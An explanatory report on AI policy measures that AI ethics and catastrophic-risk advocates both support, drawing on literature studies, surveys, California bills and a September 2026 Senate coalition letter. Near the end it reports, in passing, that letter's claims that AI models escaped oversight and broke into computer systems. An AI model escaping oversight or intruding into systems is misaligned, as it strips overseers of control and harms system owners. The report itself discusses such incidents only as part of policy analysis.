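# Policy measures backed by both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates

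## Who are the two camps, and what would it mean for them to agree on a policy?

Two groups of advocates have pressed governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), for different reasons. AI ethics advocates concentrate on harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labor abuse and injury to consumers. Catastrophic-risk advocates concentrate on harm that more powerful systems could cause, chiefly mass casualties (for example, from a biological weapon built with a model's help) and the loss of human control over AI. The two camps have argued publicly over which danger deserves the attention and money. Yet both ask lawmakers for independent audits of AI companies, mandatory disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, developer liability and legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems. They agree on these policies only to the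 extent that they mean the same things by these terms.

### The camps and the harms they put first

The best-known AI ethics advocates include Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily M. Bender. In a Scientific American essay, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that the real threats of AI include wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that costs workers part of their wages. Policy groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) turn these complaints into policy demands. When the campaign group Accountable Tech released a governance framework with both groups, AI Now's Sarah Myers West called voluntary commitments "no substitute for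 enforceable regulation", and EPIC's Ben Winters asked for privacy, antitrust and anti-discrimination measures.

Catastrophic-risk advocates are based at organizations such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, and the Center for AI Safety in California. Prominent computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, share their concern. In May 2023 the Center released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

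Many AI ethics advocates thought those last two names revealed the statement's real motive. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science for *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". On this view, companies gain when regulators spend their time on hypothetical extinction, because that leaves less time for exploited labor and stolen data. Catastrophic-risk advocates, in turn, complain that their critics dismiss the danger with insults and seldom offer arguments.

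The hostility between the two camps has a factual disagreement behind it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the feud, argues that they differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI agents will get out of control. Catastrophic-risk advocates generally expect that continued progress will at some point make uncontrollable systems possible. AI ethics advocates, at least when the essay appeared, mostly put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. This estimate affects how urgent each camp considers the problem, where it thinks research money should go, and how heavy a regulation it considers proportionate.

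Still, the two labels fit many people badly. Someone can doubt that AI will ever outsmart humans and still fear its use in a nuclear command system, or take extinction seriously and also believe that companies profit from talking about it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued in a 2022 paper she co-wrote that AI already in wide use could worsen existential dangers such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. People from the two camps also sometimes sign the same statements. Gebru and Buolamwini signed a 2023 statement on AI harms and policy from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and so did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend.

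The labels "safety" and "ethics" are both problematic. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination is not a safety issue for the people who suffer it. Using "ethics" for the other camp is misleading because some of the most prominent moral philosophers who work on AI worry mainly about the far future.

### The pause letter and the reply

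The quarrel became widely known in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The letter has collected 31,810 signatures. It was apocalyptic in places, warning of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it did not mention discrimination.

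The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper's thesis is close to the opposite of the letter's. It argues that language models stitch together plausible text without understanding it, and that the race to make them larger is already causing social and environmental harm. The four researchers published a reply on March 31 (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" and wrote that the concern should be the companies, which were "rapidly centralizing power and increasing social inequities" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed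 campaign citing their research*).

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called discrimination, misinformation and damage to labor "deeply concerning" and pointed to the institute's support for the EU AI Act and European liability rules. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that citing someone meant only that the person cited endorsed the sentence in question.

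The two documents had much in common as policy, though this got lost in the dispute. Besides the pause, the letter's signers wanted new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real, an auditing and certification industry, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The four critics wrote that they agreed with a number of these recommendations, and singled out watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices. In the body of the reply, the four also asked that companies disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products put out.

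Both sides wanted labels on synthetic media and wanted companies to bear responsibility for harm. Only the critics made demands about the treatment of workers, and only the institute called for tracking computing power. Mitchell thought the pause was unclear about which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

### The case for cooperation

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the feud was helping neither side. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argued that while "doomers" and "ethicists" trained their fire on each other, technology companies and investors were winning the argument in Washington against regulation of any kind. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and passed almost none. One venture capitalist's manifesto listed existential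 risk and tech ethics together, under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner proposed that the two camps take the hint, and they named six measures that each could support on its own terms:

- Public-sector expertise: better government salaries, faster federal hiring and proper funding for the agencies that would have to regulate AI.
- Measurement science: research into reproducible tests of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Developers leaned heavily on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and Arnold and Toner noted that this yields no metrics that anyone else can reproduce.
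- Third-party audits: examination of a company's products and practices by outsiders. The government could insist on certification for at least some of the AI it buys, and could set up a counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit public companies.
- Incident tracking: a public system with government money and powers of investigation, as aviation has, to do properly what volunteers were doing from press reports.
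- Disclosure: training data, internal test results and risk management practices, from any company whose AI affects people's rights or safety.
- Liability: a clear rule that developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI pay for the damage.

The first two items are the easy ones. They cost public money but impose no duty on any company, and a better-staffed agency or a better test is useful whichever harms one fears. The other four require a legislature to decide who must do what. Arnold and Toner leave out protections for whistleblowers and for outside researchers, which also have supporters in both camps.

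They drew on their own research and on conversations with advocates, and claimed only that the measures could "potentially" appeal to both sides. Later studies of the two research literatures test the overlap more directly. On liability, they wrote that the camps "already seem to agree in broad strokes". That is probably right, but a court would need more specific rules.

### Agreement without a shared theory

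Arnold and Toner had in mind a kind of agreement that each party joins for its own reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. He thought this helped keep society stable and let people who differ deeply show one another respect.

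People can agree on a speed limit for different reasons, an example Sunstein (1997) uses in *The Autonomy of Law in Law and Economics*. One resident of a street might want a limit of 20 miles an hour because a car nearly hit a child, another because they want quiet, and a third because they believe drivers owe pedestrians a duty of care whatever the accident figures. All three can vote for the limit without persuading one another. Incident reporting for AI could work the same way. An AI ethics advocate might want it because a man wrongly jailed after a face-matching error deserves an explanation, and a catastrophic-risk advocate might want it because small failures give warning of large ones.

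Such agreements can also break down. Sunstein describes an American law school that hired well as long as it considered each candidate separately. Then a decision forced the faculty to settle its views on diversity as a matter of theory. People who had agreed on one appointment after another could not agree on the principle, and the school "stopped working well".

Unlike the residents of the imagined street, who agree on a number, 20, but differ about why, the two AI camps often agree on a phrase, such as "independent audits", before anyone has settled what it would require. Lawrence Solum's Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) covers this looser kind of agreement, in which people accept a general aspiration while its meaning is still unclear. Such agreement can prevent conflict for a long time, but it can also conceal wide disagreement about particular cases, which emerges when someone has to draft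 the statute.

### Four questions of depth

To find out how deep an agreement on a measure runs, one can ask four things about it:

1. Do both camps want it for the same harms and the same firms?
2. Do they want the same design, down to the thresholds, deadlines and exemptions?
3. Do they want the same enforcer, whether that is a federal agency, a state attorney general or an injured person with a right to sue?
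4. What would each give up to get it?

Suppose a law required companies to enter their AI systems in a public register before release. Advocates from both camps could endorse it while having different harms and companies in mind. An AI ethics advocate would probably be thinking of the software that screens job applicants, scores tenants or matches faces for the police, much of which comes from small vendors. A catastrophic-risk advocate would be thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies train. Several US laws and bills set the threshold for these models at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.

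The two camps would also want different designs. A register of hiring software is most useful if it gives error rates by race and sex and anyone can read it. A register of frontier models might record the results of tests for help with biological weapons, and even its supporters might want some of those entries kept secret. AI ethics advocates may prefer enforcement through a civil rights agency or private lawsuits, while catastrophic-risk advocates may prefer a technical office whose staff hold security clearances.

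These problems need not prevent the law from passing, because legislators can write a register in two parts. Concessions demanded in exchange for the law are harder to resolve through drafting. Suppose Congress offers only the part covering frontier systems, on condition that federal law overrides the states' own rules on hiring software, which is called preemption. A catastrophic-risk advocate could accept this and lose little, but an AI ethics advocate would give up the rules that matter most to them for a list of systems they worry about less.

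### The laws and bills that recur

Real versions of the shared measures appear mainly in five places. The American versions focus on catastrophic risk. Recent US frontier AI laws and bills define this as a material risk that a single incident will cause roughly 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger.
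- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties of publication and reporting on large developers.
- Illinois SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at the developers of frontier models.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 is much the broadest, with rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit and separate duties for general-purpose models; *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) counts several types of disclosure among its requirements.
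- The federal FRONTIER Act is a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, lists audits, incident reporting and risk frameworks among its requirements, in tiers by size of developer. The largest would face continuing assessment by "independent verification organizations", private bodies with a government license, and the bill would preempt state laws that put new duties of transparency, auditing and incident reporting on AI developers, though BillTrack50 notes that states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

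## Do the two research fields propose the same remedies?

Arnold and Toner's list of shared measures was the judgment of two researchers. The academic literature offers a larger sample, since the ethics camp has the field of AI ethics behind it and the catastrophic-risk camp has AI safety, which also covers the everyday reliability of AI systems. If both camps want the same measures, papers in the two fields should show some evidence of it.

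Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared about 3,550 papers, half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics half is everything that FAccT and a sister conference, AI, Ethics, and Society, have published since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety half combines an existing collection of 383 papers with about 1,400 from individual researchers and the websites of 35 labs, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, university groups and policy institutes. They stopped collecting papers in July 2025.

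These choices affect the result. The ethics half omits law reviews, and the safety half omits blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. The safety half also includes a good deal of robotics and other engineering research that few catastrophic-risk advocates would consider part of their field. Most importantly, neither half includes testimony or policy briefs, so the result doesn't show what groups such as EPIC or the Future of Life Institute ask legislatures to do.

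### Which remedies the papers propose

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of 79 remedies for ethics and another of 70 for safety, and used them to label the papers. A paper from either field could receive labels from either list. The table shows their counts alongside the six measures that advocates in both camps support.

| Measure | Closest entry in the ethics list (uses) | Closest entry in the safety list (uses) |
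|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | External and internal audits (153) | Risk assessments and audits (150) |
| Disclosure | Documentation and standardization requirements (167) | Model provenance and audit trails (39) |
| Incident reporting | Adverse event reporting infrastructure (16) | None; post-deployment monitoring is nearest (50) |
| Developer liability | Redress and liability (72) | None |
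| Whistleblower protection | None | None |
| Protection for outside researchers | None | None |

Only audits have similar counts in both fields, though the labels cover a company's checks on itself as well as checks by outsiders. Most of the work in both fields is on other topics. The largest entries in the ethics list are understanding the sources of bias (453) and measuring fairness (370). The largest in the safety list are getting models to cope with unfamiliar data (217) and the science of evaluation (203).

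The gaps in the lower rows probably mean less than they seem to. Computer scientists seldom research whistleblower law, whatever their views on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge not checking this labeling against an independent judgment, so small differences between the counts should carry no weight.

Some papers recommend nearly all of these measures. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing AI in the European Union, recommends third-party audits, reporting of harms and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends a safe harbor, or legal protection from retaliation, for researchers, nonprofits and journalists who audit AI systems in good faith. Its whistleblower proposal covers employees who expose violations of civil and human rights, while recent American laws on frontier AI put more emphasis on warnings of mass casualties.

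### Shared words with different meanings

The two fields overlap more in what they worry about than in the remedies they propose. Researchers in both complain that AI systems are opaque, results are hard to reproduce, benchmarks measure the wrong things and governance is too weak. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two groups usually mean different problems when they use the same words.

Both fields propose transparency, but for different purposes. Ethics researchers tend to focus on whether someone turned down by an automated system gets an explanation they can act on, and safety researchers on whether they can see inside a model well enough to monitor and control it. On training data, ethics researchers want to know where the data came from, who owns it and whether it contains abusive material, while safety researchers want to know what the data enables a model to do and how much of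 it the model memorizes.

The two fields also differ on what governance is for. Ethics papers treat it mainly as a way to assign liability and hold someone to account, while safety papers treat it mainly as a way to keep a system robust and reliable from design through deployment. A statute focused on liability would settle whom an injured person can sue, and one focused on reliability would set testing standards. A legislature could do both, but a bill titled "AI governance" might satisfy only one camp.

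The two fields also differ on models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, anyone can download. Safety researchers mostly study how these models could be misused. Ethics researchers also ask who is accountable for them, and some papers that bridge the fields treat open release as a check on the power of the companies that would otherwise control access. A rule restricting such releases could therefore please safety researchers but alarm some ethics researchers.

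### How often the fields address each other

To measure contact between the fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read each paper and give it two marks from 1 to 4. The mark for engagement recorded how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. The mark for integration recorded how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one frame. They treated 3 and 4 as high. Of the papers with full text available, 95.4% scored low on both. The other 163 fell into three groups:

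- Coexistence (72 papers): high integration, low engagement. These papers set the concerns of both fields side by side and leave the disagreements alone.
- Bridging (59 papers): high on both. One bridging work that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite is a 2021 proposal by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas to use Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement as a model for AI policy.
- Confrontation (32 papers): high engagement, low integration. One ethics paper calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns".

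The 95.4% reflects strict scoring and the narrow subjects of most academic papers more than hostility. The model was instructed to give an ethics paper the lowest mark for engagement unless it discussed safety as a field, so a paper that only borrowed a safety technique got the lowest mark. A paper on bias in credit scoring, for example, has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Open confrontation was rare on both sides, though more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field at all (40% against 25%), usually in passing.

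The marks are only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own marks where they found the reasons convincing, after which kappa was 0.68 and 0.62. Some of this increase came from the researchers adopting the model's view. They also checked only 100 of the more than 3,000 papers in the large group, so some papers there may belong elsewhere.

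Within the 163 papers, the results for auditing and incident reporting are odd. A theme covering these forms of public oversight appears in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety and only 1 of the 21 from ethics, yet it appears in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront the safety field. An ethics researcher can evidently reject the safety field's account of the danger and still argue for outside oversight, much as Sunstein's theory would predict. These counts are small, however, and a language model did this coding too, with no independent human check.

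The same coding recorded whether each paper accepted the risks and remedies it discussed. Papers endorsed them in 71% of cases, accepted them with conditions in 26% and contested them in just over 1%. If that is roughly right, researchers who address the other field disagree mostly about conditions, which would become thresholds and exemptions in a statute.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead of content. From 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they selected those containing at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442. They used the keywords in each paper to class 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They then classed authors the same way and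 mapped the co-authorship links among the 4,564 with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, clearly more than would be expected if field labels were assigned at random. To find out who connects the fields, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% in 88%. Roytburg and Miller concluded that the exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few central people.

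Their own comparison data weaken that conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% carried 86.4%. Well-connected people are central to almost any network of co-authors, and the divide between the fields makes them only slightly more so. The evidence on distance is also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to reach from within their own field than from safety.

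The keywords are also a problem, because "transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list. Just over half of the authors in the network counted as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two isolated communities. Researchers probably do prefer to collaborate within their own field, but this is weak evidence about policy, since two people who have never written a paper together can still call for the same law.

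### Asking experts about the remedies directly

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for developers of large general-purpose models. About 29 of the experts worked on AI safety and 14 on discrimination and bias. Respondents rated each measure separately against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public safety, and discrimination.

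Most experts thought several of the shared measures would help against all four risks. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91% said this of reporting incidents and sharing security information. The range was 62 to 87% for third-party audits before release and 66 to 75% for whistleblower protection. Almost two-thirds put third-party audits among their ten preferred measures. Several experts also proposed liability, which was not on the list.

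This survey is the best evidence that the same remedies could serve both camps, though its respondents were a small and probably sympathetic group. Only a quarter of those invited completed it, and three of the six researchers who ran it worked for the Future of Life Institute. The headline percentages combine all the experts' answers, so they don't show whether the discrimination specialists supported audits as much as the safety specialists did. Some respondents doubted that audits would catch bias or slow-moving harm.

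The survey also left out most of what the two camps might disagree about. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine every measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator, which set aside who should enforce the measures and most of the difficulties of designing them. The questions covered only large general-purpose models, so they excluded vendors of hiring and tenant-screening software. As the researchers point out, respondents could believe that a measure would work without wanting it adopted, since they did not have to weigh its cost.

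A later panel offers some support for aiming rules at the large developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts used a common scale to rate 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities. The experts did not rate specific laws, but they assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

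### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even if the remedies match, AI ethics advocates have a reason not to join forces with catastrophic-risk advocates. They objected that the 2023 extinction statement drew effort away from present harms. This objection, now known as the distraction argument, covers money and talent as well as regulators' time. A Nature editorial made the case in June 2023 under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that he saw no reason not to care about both present harms and catastrophic risks.

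The argument depends on a chain of causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took one version apart, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and these in turn pull effort away from present harms. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment, and that fears of catastrophe grew out of the boom. They did concede that technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. (Uuk, who also led the survey of remedies, works for the Future of Life Institute.)

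Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the second and third experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

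Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its capacity for immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results for immediate harms as mixed and say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not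 substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion, that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

That goes too far, because the experiment measured how individuals answered a survey after reading a few headlines. It is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, and the complaint was mainly about those. A legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect present harms even while the public worries about both present harms and catastrophic risks.

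## What have the two camps signed together?

Open letters and registered positions on bills are imperfect evidence of what organizations will ask a legislature for, but they are better than academic papers and expert surveys, which record what individual researchers think. The main joint documents run from a statement at a British summit in 2023 to a letter to the US Senate in September 2026.

### The 2023 summit communique

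The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, mainly about the dangers of frontier models. Twelve of the civil society participants thought this emphasis neglected harms that were already happening, and they signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The center, a digital rights group in Washington, was one of the twelve.

The signers wanted governments to begin by enforcing the laws that already apply to AI. They also wanted new laws to require independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, establish legal liability when things go wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They called mandatory transparency a baseline protection. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework" and that independent evaluators should get access to data on terms that regulators and researchers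 set. The statement doesn't mention incident reporting or whistleblowers.

Its examples are all present uses of AI, such as software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools. The signers cited dangers from later systems as a further reason to act, and argued that a society without the laws and institutions to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones.

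Most of the signers come from the AI ethics camp, including AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Deborah Raji, who studies AI audits. The exception is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety signed. Their absence proves little, because the signers were all summit participants and the document doesn't list who else could have signed. Still, one think tank's signature is weak evidence that the catastrophic-risk camp accepted this agenda.

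Several later appeals each dealt with a single measure: a 2024 letter on a safe harbor for outside researchers, the "Right to Warn" letter from AI company staff the same year, and a 2025 campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Two California bills are a better test of support for the whole package, because organizations had to take a position on specific text.

### Two California bills

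SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models, contained much of what both camps say they want. The California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee analyzed it in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Before using or releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and let the state attorney general enforce it.

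The committee listed 39 supporters. Many were AI safety organizations, such as Redwood Research and the student group MIT AI Alignment, and others were small AI companies and investors. A few came from outside AI safety and the AI industry, including the state council of the service workers' union SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation. The list did not include AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, EPIC, Consumer Reports or Common Sense Media. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, offered support only if Wiener amended the bill. The 21 opponents, two of which wanted amendments, were nearly all business groups.

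That list predates the final votes, so it omits later supporters such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes how the coalition formed, based on anonymous sources who backed the bill. The bill had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Economic Security Project Action wanted the benefits of AI shared broadly and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others. According to the account, CalCompute went into the same bill as the safety rules, apparently as part of a deal. SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor seemed to be mostly about cloned voices and lost jobs. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, wrote that some of the actors who supported it dismissed the possibility of catastrophe.

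An alliance like this can pass a bill, but the agreement is looser than in Sunstein's speed limit example, where everyone wants the same limit. Here one party wanted a computing cluster, another wanted safety tests, and each accepted the other's proposal.

Some academics also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued that it would stifle innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The legislature passed it anyway, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

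Astral Codex Ten doubts that "a single person in the world" holds this opinion. AI ethics advocates come fairly close, since they have long wanted rules for small, specialized systems such as hiring software. But they want those rules because of discrimination, whereas SB 1047 addressed mass casualties and enormous damage, so extending it to smaller models would have done little for rejected job applicants.

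Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew a wider coalition. The same California Assembly committee listed 56 supporters in September 2025, although Encode appears three times under different names. Along with the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, the list includes:

- the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes human rights and democratic values in AI policy;
- privacy groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Oakland Privacy, which had moved from conditional to full support;
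- Common Sense Media and several parents' organizations;
- the California Federation of Labor Unions;
- TechEquity Action. The committee had quoted TechEquity's principles on AI in jobs, housing and health care in its analysis of SB 1047, but the group had registered no position on that bill.

AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and EPIC were missing again. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, was also missing. The number of opponents fell to nine, and four of them wanted amendments.

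By then SB 53 required less of companies. Recent amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, ended whistleblower protection for contractors such as outside auditors and red teamers, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. The committee called the bill's enforcement mechanism and penalty "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047. Anthropic supported the bill and welcomed its use of disclosure requirements instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

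The lists don't establish that the two camps unite only behind weak bills, because they record support for the two bills at different stages. Some groups endorsed SB 53 before its final amendments. For example, Encode (2025) and other organizations wrote on August 7 to support the July 17 text. The list also doesn't show which supporters minded losing the audits.

### The September 2026 letter to the Senate

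A year later the main negotiation was in Congress. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

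On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders about what such a law should contain. ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter and was one of the signers. They made three firm demands:

- Binding standards: the government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent audits: outsiders should evaluate advanced models and the way companies develop them. The signers wanted more scrutiny before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one.
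- A federal floor: Congress should set a strong minimum and leave states free to go further.

The signers called these the minimum they would expect from a federal framework. They mention whistleblower protection once, near the end, among other measures that deserve attention, such as additional safety requirements for children's chatbots. They don't ask for developer liability or for protection of outside researchers. They complain that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, but they don't ask that companies be required to report them. They say that voluntary transparency is not enough without binding standards and that evaluations should be "transparent". (A week earlier, another coalition letter that ARI published had asked President Trump to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models.) Of the six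 measures that both camps support, only independent audits are a firm and distinct demand in the Senate letter.

The signers justify these demands mostly by the risk of catastrophe. They wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and pointed to incidents that summer in which AI models escaped oversight and broke into computer systems. In one sentence they accuse the companies of releasing products that endanger users. The letter does not mention discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. The two camps had clashed publicly over warnings of extinction in 2023, yet Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause signed a letter with this wording.

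The table sorts the 20 organizations by their main agenda. Several could go in more than one row, and the placement of Humans in Control in the first row is based on its name.

| Main agenda | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk and control of advanced AI (6) | The Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
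| AI policy in general, including both present and catastrophic harms (2) | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI |
| Consumer protection and accountability of technology companies (4) | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Democracy, political reform and progressive campaigning (4) | Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Demand Progress Action, Issue One |
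| Children, young people and families (3) | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Economic security (1) | Economic Security Project Action |

Twelve of the 20 are thus outside the AI policy world. They also differ politically, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the progressive Demand Progress Action, but a coalition can include both left and right without including both AI camps. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen count as AI ethics advocates in the broad sense, because they work on injury to consumers. Neither belongs to the research community around Gebru, Buolamwini and Bender, and none of that community's institutes signed. None of the 20 is mainly a civil rights organization.

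The individual signers lean further toward catastrophic risk. They include Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for years, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of superhuman AI. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed.

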